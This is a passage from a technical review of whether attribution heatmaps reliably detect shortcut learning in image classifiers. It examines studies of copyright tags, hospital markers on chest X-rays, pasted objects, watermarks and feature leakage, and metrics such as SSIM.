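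Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to group them. It computes a map for every picture in a class, shrinks each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells, and links it to the maps most similar to it. Maps with many links to each other and few to other maps form a cluster. To estimate the number of clusters, SpRAy computes the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. Each nearly separate cluster adds an eigenvalue close to zero, so SpRAy counts the eigenvalues that come before a sudden jump in value.

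For the Fisher vector classifier, the heatmaps for the horse class fell into four clusters. One highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and similar surroundings, and the other two highlighted the tag, one in portrait-format pictures and the other in landscape-format pictures. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate out the tag, because it covers few pixels and the photographs grouped by overall scene and colour.

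SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network. The network accepts only square images, so the team had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes, and noticed it only after examining SpRAy's clusters. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly.

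Lapuschkin and colleagues did not test every finding in this way. The neural network's performance on horses also seemed to vary with the presence of hurdles. They put this down to the pose of a jumping horse, because the maps highlighted the horse and rider and not the hurdle. That explanation is plausible, but it assumes that the maps correctly show what the network used.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

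Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) suspected from the start that networks could exploit differences between hospitals. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, they collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

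AUC is the probability that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It did no better on either source alone, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Ranking patients only by hospital gave 0.861 on the combined images, so much of the 0.931 probably came from telling the hospitals apart.

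To test this, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every group but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
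| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia. Even so, the gap between internal and external performance almost vanishes when both hospitals have the same pneumonia rate. Equalizing the rates is an intervention on the training data, and it gives good evidence that the networks used the hospital of origin. It can't show which marks in the image identified the hospital.

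The study's heatmaps explain a different network, which was trained to identify the hospital and did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. When they adjusted the maps to bring out only the strongest regions, some highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

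These maps support the claim that the token can reveal the hospital. They do not establish whether the pneumonia network used the token, and nobody tested this by erasing it. Erasing it might have changed little, since many other regions carried the same information. Zech and colleagues themselves call heatmaps an inexact way to identify what drives a prediction. They discovered another identifying feature, the inverted colours of the emergency department's X-rays, only by looking through the images.

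### COVID-19 and the marks on the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. These teams had often taken the images of infected patients from one source and the rest from another, so any systematic difference between the sources would predict the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way, combining 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from journal figures and websites with images from the NIH.

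The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse elsewhere, although those images all came from one region. DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler networks and stricter labels, but the performance gap remained.

The maps came from expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baseline images instead of using a single black one. The baselines were X-rays of patients without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the left and right markers, arrows, image edges, the shoulders, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

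DeGrave and colleagues had expected the data to contain shortcuts, but they used the maps to find specific features to test. They swapped the markers between an X-ray of a COVID-19 patient and one of an uninfected patient. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the infected patient's score as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the uninfected patient's score more.

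They also tested the shoulders, because patients' shoulders tended to be at the top edge of the COVID-19 images. Moving the shoulders to the top corners in an uninfected patient's image multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700, again more than almost all random patches did.

These edits confirm that the network uses the highlighted markers and shoulders, at least in the images tested. The evidence is weaker for the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. DeGrave and colleagues reasoned that radiologists don't routinely use these areas to assess COVID-19, and that the areas probably reflect how patients were positioned. But radiologists' practice doesn't show what the network uses, so the maps remain the main evidence that it uses these areas.

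They also trained a generative network to make uninfected patients' X-rays look like those of COVID-19 patients, and vice versa. The network changed the lungs, the markers and the image borders, and the classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the other class. This shows that the changes together affected the classification, but not how much each one contributed.

Testing at a new hospital can miss shortcuts that also exist there. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken in both the American and the Spanish data. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both datasets, a network could use it and still pass the test at the new hospital.

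### Why these successes give no false alarm rate

A method's false alarm rate is the share of unused features that it highlights. To calculate it, researchers have to count how often the maps highlight features that the model is known to ignore. None of these studies did this. The researchers looked for suspicious highlights, tested some of them and published the ones that the tests confirmed.

Suppose an image dataset contains 100 suspicious features, such as tags and borders, and a classifier uses 5 of them. One attribution method highlights those 5 and 2 that the classifier doesn't use. Another highlights the same 5 and 50 that it doesn't use. If researchers check every highlight by editing images and publish only the confirmed shortcuts, the published results will show the same 5 discoveries for both methods. But someone who trusts an unchecked highlight will be right 5 times out of 7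 with the first method and 5 times out of 55 with the second.

False alarms on sensible features, such as a horse's body, are even less likely to be noticed, because nobody has a reason to edit the picture to test them. The published cases also provide little evidence about misses, because a shortcut that no heatmap reveals may never be discovered. The neural network that ignored the copyright tag is a useful exception, but one tag and one network are too few to estimate a rate.

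### OSCAR: comparing maps across three networks

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) propose OSCAR, a statistical test to replace the inspection of single maps. OSCAR compares heatmaps from three networks. Suppose an auditor suspects that a detector of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) uses signs of the patient's sex. The first network is the detector itself, the second learns the same task from data in which effusion is equally common in men and women, and the third learns to predict sex. If the detector uses the shortcut, its maps should resemble those of the sex network in ways that the second network's maps do not.

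OSCAR divides each map into regions and ranks them by average attribution. It then takes each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one list of ranks per network. Next it uses the balanced network's ranks to predict those of the other two by linear regression. The differences between the actual and predicted ranks are the residuals, e, and the main measure is their correlation:

ρ = corr( e_detector , e_sex )

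OSCAR shuffles the regions 10,000 times and recalculates ρ each time to test whether the original value could have arisen by chance. A map of each region's contribution to ρ shows where the two networks agree.

Achara and colleagues built the shortcuts into their training data. Of 5,000 X-rays with effusion, 4,975 came from women, and of 5,000 without it, 4,975 came from men. They did something similar with hair colour and gender in celebrity photographs, and with Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 for X-rays and from 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, and reached 0.89 for brain scans. As they made the training data more balanced, the correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and below zero for faces.

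They also tested how well a simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from a network's internal features. For one X-ray architecture, the AUC was similar for the skewed network (0.924) and the balanced one (0.909), although the balanced network performed much better on the group of patients it handled worst. How well sex could be predicted from the features was therefore a poor guide to whether the network relied on it. The OSCAR correlation distinguished the two networks better.

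OSCAR still depends on the maps, which in the main experiments came from Grad-CAM. If Grad-CAM wrongly highlighted the same regions for the detector and the sex network, the correlation could be high even if the detector used no shortcut. Comparing them with the balanced network removes only errors that all three maps share. Achara and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and acknowledge that poor attributions would undermine any method of this kind. The shuffling test may also overstate significance, because neighbouring regions in a Grad-CAM map tend to have similar scores and shuffling breaks up that pattern. The auditor must already suspect a particular attribute and have labels for it, but doesn't need to know where it appears in the image.

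In an experiment that comes closer to an intervention, Achara and colleagues used the maps to adjust the network internally, turning down the regions linked to the shortcut and turning up those linked to the task. The table gives accuracy for the worst-served group, with scrambled maps as a control.

| Images and network | Unchanged | OSCAR maps | Scrambled maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
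| Faces, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| X-rays, ResNet50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| X-rays, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The large gain in ResNet50 on faces is good evidence that OSCAR had found regions that mattered. There was little or no gain on X-rays, which Achara and colleagues suggest is because effusion has no fixed location, so one map can't mark the right regions for every patient.

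### Editing X-rays instead of reading maps

Other recent studies use generative models to edit X-rays and check whether the prediction changes. *RoentMod* (2025) presents one such model and treats image editing as a separate approach to finding shortcuts, alongside heatmaps. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes ten effusion detectors trained on data with progressively stronger links between effusion and the view, the direction from which the X-ray was taken. Changing the view in an image changed the prediction in 11% of cases for the detector trained with no such link and in 47% for the one trained with the strongest. The detectors' AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the shortcut.

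This kind of test doesn't need a heatmap, but it needs an editor that changes only the intended feature. *RoentMod* mentions an earlier system, RadEdit, that limits edits to areas a person has drawn, partly to stop the model from accidentally adding medical devices.

Heatmap studies often judge maps by whether they agree with annotations. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compares Grad-CAM maps from two networks with annotated findings in three collections of X-rays and reports how often a map points to the annotated area. This agreement doesn't show that the classifier used that area.

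Researchers could use edited X-rays for the missing check by computing maps for detectors that they know respond to the view and for others that don't. A small planted tag makes a clearer test, because the view affects the whole picture and no single region is the right one to highlight.

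## Captions and pasted objects that the classifier ignores

Experimenters who add a feature to an image know where it is and can remove it, so they can check whether a heatmap shows its importance correctly. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs with class names written on them. They asked people to judge from heatmaps whether a network relied more on the caption or on the rest of the picture. People were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

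### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues trained four networks on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. Each network's training pictures had a different noise level p, the probability that a random word, such as "rabbit", replaced the correct caption (30% at p = 0.3). At p = 0, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom.

A network could learn the words, the objects or both, so they tested all four networks on photographs without captions, where high accuracy would mean that a network did not need the caption. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture at every noise level, even when every training caption had matched its label. For cucumbers, accuracy rose with the noise level, which suggests that a network trained on reliable captions had come to depend on them.

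Fifty workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, took part in the human study. The study used only the networks trained with 0% and 100% noise, and maps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Each worker judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of class and method. In each task, the worker saw four photographs with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

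In more than half of the conditions, the workers' ratings either showed no significant difference between the two cues or favoured the wrong one. Workers marked similar shares of their right and wrong answers as very confident. Whenever one of the two methods conveyed the right answer, the other did not. For cabs, workers who saw maps of the 0% noise network thought the caption mattered more, although the network relied mainly on the picture.

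That cab result is the failure this report covers, because the caption was correlated with the label and people thought it influenced the classifier more than it did. At 100% noise, the caption had no connection to the class, so highlighting it would be a false alarm unrelated to any correlation in the data.

The evidence has two gaps. Good accuracy without captions shows that a network doesn't need the caption, but the network may still respond to it. A network that recognises a cab from either the car or the word will pass the test. Writing "cucumber" on a picture of a cab would be a stricter test. The study also measured how people interpreted the maps, not how much credit the maps gave each area. Workers may notice a few bright letters more easily than the same amount of credit spread over a whole car.

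### Testing a concept instead of reading a map

The paper's own method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), measures how sensitive the network's prediction of a class is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. To find out whether stripes matter for "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by the network's activations in one layer. The vector v, perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, points toward "more striped".

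Write a(x) for the layer's activations on picture x and h for the zebra score computed from them. The sensitivity of the score to stripes is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

S(x) is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activations move slightly in the striped direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random pictures. They discard the concept if its scores don't differ reliably from 0.5.

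In the caption experiment, the examples used to define the caption concept were captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. The TCAV scores agreed closely with the accuracy test for both cabs and cucumbers. However, a user must already suspect the captions to test for them. The workers also did not try to interpret TCAV scores, so the 52% does not come from a direct comparison of the two approaches.

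### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, measured the attributions in the maps directly. They cut out objects of ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them at random positions into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each pairing of object and scene had 1,000 pictures, so dogs were as common in bedrooms as in cornfields. They trained one network to classify the objects and another to classify the scenes in the same pictures.

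The scene network was right on 94.0% of pictures with objects and on 95.5% of the same scenes without them. Given only the objects on a grey background, it was right 9.8% of the time, which is about chance for ten classes, so the objects didn't help it. They were also uncorrelated with the scene label, so correlation can't explain the error when a map highlights them.

One of the three measures Yang and Kim proposed, the model contrast score, is the average credit an object gets in the object network minus the credit it gets in the scene network, so a good method should score high. TCAV did best, Grad-CAM was a close second, and SmoothGrad was third.

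The input dependence rate, measured only on the scene network, is the share of pictures in which the pasted object gets less credit than the part of the scene it covers gets when the object is absent. Randomly chosen regions score about 50%. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the highest rates, which means they produced the fewest false alarms.

To measure the input independence rate, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding the dog to a scene barely changed the network's scores. In one example, the scores moved by 0.2, compared with an overall size of 31.9. They then counted the pictures in which the credit for that region changed by less than 10%. Grad-CAM and the gradient again did well, but in over 80% of pictures, most other methods gave the region much more credit after the dog was added. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation clearly highlighted the dog.

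A map that never changed would get a perfect score on the last measure, so a good result there is not enough. The gradient did well on that measure but poorly on the contrast between the two networks. The network also may not ignore the adjusted dog. The dog's total effect is close to zero, but some of its pixels may raise a score while others lower it by the same amount. A method that highlights the pixels that raise the score would then be right about those pixels.

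### A dog that goes with the label

In another experiment, the pasted object did predict the label. Yang and Kim pasted a dog into every picture of a bamboo forest and every picture in a varying number of other scene classes. They trained a network on each version of the dataset and tested it on bamboo forests with and without the dog.

| Scene classes that contain the dog | Accuracy on bamboo forests with the dog | Accuracy without the dog |
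|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 97% | 78% |
| 3 of 10 | 96% | 81% |
| 6 of 10 | 95% | 81% |
| 7 of 10 | 92% | 93% |
| 9 of 10 | 92% | 93% |
| 10 of 10 | 95% | 93% |

When only bamboo forests had a dog, the dog identified the class perfectly, and removing it lowered accuracy on the forests by 19 percentage points. The network still recognised most of them, so it had learned to use both the dog and the forest. When seven to nine classes had a dog, the dog was still informative, because a picture without one could not be a bamboo forest, but removing it no longer reduced accuracy on the forests. Those networks are therefore the ones to use when testing whether heatmaps highlight a correlated feature that the classifier does not use.

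Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog fell as the dog became more common, closely tracking the loss of accuracy when the dog was removed. TCAV tracked that loss slightly better. The other methods changed much less. Guided backpropagation showed the dog's outline whether or not the network relied on it.

Zhou and colleagues object to using a correlated object as the ground truth for heatmaps. The background scene also predicts the label perfectly, so a network could rely on it alone, and a heatmap that didn't highlight the dog would then be correct. The removal test partly addresses this objection, but they doubt the test too, because the altered pictures are unlike the training data.

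Yang and Kim's figures count against this explanation. Bamboo forests had a dog in every training set, so a forest without a dog was new to every network. If novelty caused the drop in accuracy, the network trained with dogs in all ten classes should also show a large drop, because its training set had no pictures without one. Its accuracy fell by only two points. The large drops occurred when the dog helped to identify the class, which is good evidence that those networks used it.

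Zhou and colleagues raise two other points that are harder to answer. A network may use the absence of a dog as evidence for a bedroom, in which case it is correct to highlight the place where a dog could have been. The background around a cut-out dog also reveals the dog's shape, so a map that highlights only the background might still reflect use of the dog. Zhou and colleagues avoid these problems by relabelling the pictures so that only the added feature predicts the label, and by counting every place where that feature could appear.

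### Credit for a block without a digit

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built pictures from two blocks, one above the other. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which was also the label. The other, called the null block, always contained the same square with diagonal lines. The digit was at the top in half of the pictures and at the bottom in the rest.

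The networks classified 99.99% of test pictures correctly. Setting every pixel of the null block to zero left almost all predictions unchanged. Yet the gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks and showed digit-like shapes in the null block.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the networks had learned to detect digits in both places, and that the gradient for one picture therefore also highlighted where digits appear in other pictures. They call this feature leakage. To test this, they trained networks on pictures with the digit always at the top. The gradients then highlighted the digit and left the null block dark. When they moved the digit to the bottom, the networks' accuracy fell to about 55%, close to chance, so the networks had learned to recognize digits only at the top.

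A simple example shows how leakage arises. Suppose a picture consists of five numbers, one of which equals the label (+1 or −1) while the other four are zero. The function f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ always returns the correct label. Its gradient is 1 for all five numbers, whichever one holds the signal. This is the correct derivative, since raising any of the zeros would raise the output, but it does not show which number produced the output for this picture.

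A more flexible network could in principle have a different gradient for each picture, but Shah and colleagues prove that leakage can occur there too. In their simplified data, a picture is a row of d blocks:

x = (ηg₁, …, yu + ηgⱼ, …, ηg_d)

Here y is the label (+1 or −1), u is a fixed pattern, and the g terms are random noise scaled by a small number η. The signal's position j is random but always in the first half of the row, so the second half contains only noise in every picture.

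The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width. Earlier work had shown that if training such a network converges, it reaches a maximum-margin classifier, which makes the smallest score in favour of a correct label as large as possible. Shah and colleagues prove that, for η below 1/(10d), there is a maximum-margin classifier whose gradient has the same nonzero size on every block in the first half and is zero on every block in the second half. This gradient separates blocks that sometimes hold a signal from blocks that never do, but it doesn't show which block holds the signal in a given picture. Networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way on ten-number inputs, with equal gradients on all five possible signal positions.

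The null block's pattern is the same in every picture, so it doesn't correlate with the label, and in that sense the failure isn't leakage. But attribution methods score pixels, and the pixels in the top block do correlate with the label across the dataset, because half of the pictures have a digit there. The network uses those pixels in only some pictures, but the map highlights them in the others too.

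Shah and colleagues concede that the gradients seem natural in hindsight, because gradients show how the null block would have to change to affect the output. But they argue that the gradients still mislead users, who want to know which parts of the actual picture the prediction depends on and may conclude that the null block is one of them.

They found the same leakage with integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion. The occlusion result complicates the claim that the networks ignore the null block. Covering parts of the square must have changed the score, or occlusion would not have highlighted it. When they zeroed the pixels, they checked the predicted class, which can stay the same while the score changes. It is safer to conclude that the decision doesn't depend on the null block, even if the score responds to it a little.

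### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training aims to produce a network that small, deliberate changes to an image can't fool. It alters each training image slightly to increase the network's error, then trains the network on the altered version. Shah and colleagues found that the gradients of networks trained this way highlighted only the digit. The other five attribution methods also stopped leaking on these networks.

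They saw a similar difference on photographs, where nobody knows which pixels matter. They ranked pixels by gradient, kept either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked ones, and trained new networks on each set of images. For ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the lowest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy whenever they kept less than about 40% of the picture. For adversarially trained networks, the highest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy. As in other retraining tests, the new networks may use different features from the original ones.

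*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) offers a partial explanation. Each picture in its experiment contained a digit and an irrelevant letter "A", and the researchers added noise to one or the other. An ordinary network tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the gap was much larger for an adversarially trained network. If changes to an irrelevant area barely affect the score, the gradient there must be small.

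In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) used the same two-block pictures and quantified the leakage by measuring the overall size of the integrated gradients scores in the null block.

| Training method | Leakage into the null block | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.657 | 99.12% |
| Adversarial, with one-step changes | 3.324 | 99.02% |
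| Adversarial, with changes refined over several steps | 2.313 | 98.97% |
| Penalty on large gradients of the class score | 3.461 | 94.56% |
| Yang and colleagues' own penalty | 2.259 | 93.05% |

The stronger form of adversarial training reduced leakage by 37%, less than the clean maps in the earlier study suggest. The network with a penalty on its gradients withstood one kind of attack on 21% of pictures, compared with none for the ordinary network, but it leaked almost as much as the ordinary network did. The leakage measure isn't scaled to the credit on the digit, so a network with smaller scores overall would also appear to leak less.

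Yang and colleagues treat leakage as a defect of the network, which responds to an area it should ignore, while Shah and colleagues treat it mainly as a reason to distrust the map. Both views fit the finding that adversarial retraining helps. But retraining produces a different network, so it can't correct the map of a classifier that a hospital already uses, and a clean map of the new network doesn't show what the old one relied on.

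### Edges, brightness and contrast

Leakage explains why a heatmap can highlight a place where other pictures have a signal, but not why guided backpropagation outlines a dog when applied to a scene classifier, since the dog was uninformative wherever it appeared. Yang and Kim attribute the outline to the method's tendency to highlight edges. They also warn that methods that multiply by the input, including integrated gradients, are likely to highlight anything clearly visible in it.

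Clark and colleagues tested how much such visual properties matter compared with what a network has learned. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In the second, half of the pictures in each class had the watermark, and in the third, none did.

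The networks trained on the skewed version did use the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on pictures with the same skew but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The networks trained on the balanced version had an AUC of 0.89 whether or not the test pictures included watermarks.

The maps barely reflected this difference, so someone looking at them could hardly tell a classifier with the shortcut from one without it. For all three kinds of network, pixels in the watermarked area got about twice the average credit when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. Across five attribution methods, the presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in credit, while whether the network had learned from skewed or balanced data explained only 2% or 3%.

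The heatmaps attributed the most importance to the watermark for networks trained without watermarks. Some of that attribution may be correct, because adding watermarks to half of the test pictures did disturb these networks' output, lowering their AUC from 0.90 to 0.87. The balanced networks might also use the watermark as a suppressor. Neither possibility explains why the attributed importance was so similar across networks that had learned such different things.

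The maps resembled the output of a simple edge filter, which has no access to any network. To separate the effect of edges from that of brightness, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones, and trained new networks. The pictures and their edges stayed the same, and the networks were as accurate as before. The watermark now reduced the credit that a gradient-based version of SHAP and one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation gave to its area. It also reduced the credit from integrated gradients for networks trained on watermarked pictures. These methods therefore depended heavily on the size of the input numbers. Another variant of relevance propagation and a method similar to guided backpropagation still gave the watermark extra credit, which suggests that they responded to edges.

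Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) found something similar in *XAI-TRIS*. On generated images, popular attribution methods often did no better than edge detectors or random scores at finding the features related to the label.

Not every map highlights whatever is visible. The neural network's maps of horses, for example, correctly left the copyright tag dark. But a map can highlight a bright watermark with sharp edges for reasons unrelated to the watermark's link with the label, so a highlighted watermark is weak evidence of a shortcut.

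## Hospital tags on X-rays: false alarms and missed shortcuts

Engineers who check heatmaps for shortcuts usually don't know which shortcut to look for. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested explanation methods in that situation, comparing networks that relied on a planted hospital tag with networks that did not. Heatmaps for the networks that did not rely on the tag still often resembled a map that highlights only the tag. People who had not heard about the planted features did not clearly reject the networks that relied on them.

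### Three signals in three datasets

Adebayo and colleagues used X-rays of children's hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. The hand networks sorted 12,282 training images into five age groups, and the knee networks graded arthritis from 0 to 4 in 5,778 images. The researchers planted a signal in the images of only one class, which for the hands was the pre-puberty group. The signal was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

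To check whether a network relied on a signal, they intervened on the images. Let j be the class that had the signal in training. They took images that the network assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how many moved to class j:

spurious score = P( prediction with the signal = j | prediction without it ≠ j )

Networks with a score above 0.85 counted as relying on the signal. Those with scores below 0.1 for all three signals and every class counted as normal.

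The attribution methods were the input gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. For each condition, the researchers trained five networks from different random starting values and averaged the results.

### Four comparisons between maps

Each measure compares two maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which combines differences in brightness, contrast and structure. Identical images score 1, and images with nothing in common score about 0. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

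| Measure | Map | Compared with | Intended meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Network that relies on the tag, image with the tag | Ideal map that highlights only the tag | The method reveals the shortcut |
| Cause for concern | Network that relies on the tag, image without the tag | Normal network, same image | The map gives the user no warning |
| False alarm | Normal network, image with the tag | Network that relies on the tag, same image | A user could mistake the normal network for one with the shortcut |
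| False alarm against the ideal map | Normal network, image with the tag | Ideal map that highlights only the tag | The method credits a tag that the network doesn't use |

These are the results for the tag when the ideal map is the standard:

| Images and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
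| Hands, false alarm | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees, known signal | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, false alarm | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, known signal | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, false alarm | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can confirm that a network relies on a visible signal the user already suspects, but that the methods also seem to attribute predictions to the tag when the network doesn't rely on it. They report similar findings for the stripes.

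The gap between the two measures is the useful quantity for a user who sees a highlighted tag. The known-signal value minus the other measure was 0.09 to 0.21 on hands, 0.01 to 0.13 on knees, and −0.05 to 0.07 on dogs. With the plain gradient on dogs, the normal networks' maps were closer to the ideal map than the maps of the networks that relied on the tag.

Guided backpropagation had the highest known-signal and false-alarm values. This may be because it tends to outline edges, and a text tag has many. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), the method produced similar-looking maps for a picture and for the same picture multiplied by the output of an edge detector.

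The normal networks were presumably trained on images without the planted tag, so, as with the watermarks, a correlation in their training data can't explain the highlighting. The experiment does not show how much more the tag would be highlighted if it were correlated with the label.

### Could the false alarm be real use?

A spurious score below 0.1 means that adding the tag rarely changes the predicted class to class j. As with the block without a digit, the class score may still change. Suppose a network gives an X-ray a 70% probability of "late puberty" and a 5% probability of "pre-puberty", and adding the tag raises the probability of "pre-puberty" to 25%. The prediction stays the same, so this image adds nothing to the spurious score. But attribution methods explain the class score, and the tag raised it a lot, so a map that attributes some of the score to the tag is correct.

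The cut-off also lets a network count as normal if the tag changes its prediction in almost one image in ten, so part of the measured false alarm may reflect real use of the tag. To find out how much, researchers could measure how adding the tag changes the class score and compare that with the change from random patches of the same size, as DeGrave and colleagues did for X-ray markers.

The similarity index adds another uncertainty. For two small patches x and y, it is

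SSIM = [ (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) ] / [ (μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂) ]

μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance of the two patches. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. If the patches contain unrelated noise with the same average and variance, the covariance is zero and the formula reduces to c₂ / (2σ² + c₂). On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, c₂ is usually 0.0009. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 then gives a similarity of 0.01, while a standard deviation of 0.005 gives 0.95.

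So the index can rate two faint maps as nearly identical even if they have nothing in common. Adebayo and colleagues describe their maps for the hand X-rays as "quite faint", and the ideal map is dark everywhere except at the tag. A normal network's map could score as similar to the ideal map because both are mostly dark, even if it barely highlights the tag.

The ideal map is also too strict a standard for networks that rely on the tag. A network with a spurious score of 0.9 may still use the bones. A map that highlights both the bones and the tag would then be correct, but it would have a lower known-signal value than a map that highlights only the tag.

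In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, adding a hospital tag to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. They measured the share of the tag's pixels that fell within the 10% of the image with the most credit, rather than similarity to an ideal map. This measure doesn't penalise credit elsewhere. SHAP did very well on tags but worse on thin bright lines. It scores whole patches of the image, and Sun and colleagues point out that a patch is likely to cover a small tag completely.

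Guided backpropagation gave the tag about the same credit whether or not the training data had contained any tags. This doesn't add evidence of a false alarm, because Sun and colleagues scored only images in which adding the tag changed the prediction. In those images, even a network trained without tags responded to the tag, so some credit was correct. Their rule that an ideal method should score zero for such a network conflicts with how they chose the images.

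### Blur that the network uses and the map misses

When the networks relied on the blurred background, the known-signal values fell to between 0.13 and 0.35. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reliably reveal a signal that people can't easily see, even when the user knows about it.

The size of the failure is uncertain, partly because it is less clear what a correct map of a blur looks like. A network could recognise the blur from the boundary between a sharp hand and a smooth background. A map that highlighted only that boundary would then be correct but would not look much like one that highlights the whole background. The paper's main results for blurred hands are also between 0.13 and 0.21, while its appendix gives values from 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays.

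### What a low similarity means when the tag is absent

Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. On those images, the cause-for-concern values for networks trained on the tag were between 0.32 and 0.42 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and between 0.64 and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal.

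The values for guided backpropagation fit this reading, since its maps were at least moderately similar for the two kinds of network. For the other methods, the similarity was weak or only just above weak on the researchers' own scale. Their maps differed considerably between the two kinds of network, which by the logic of the measure might have alerted a user.

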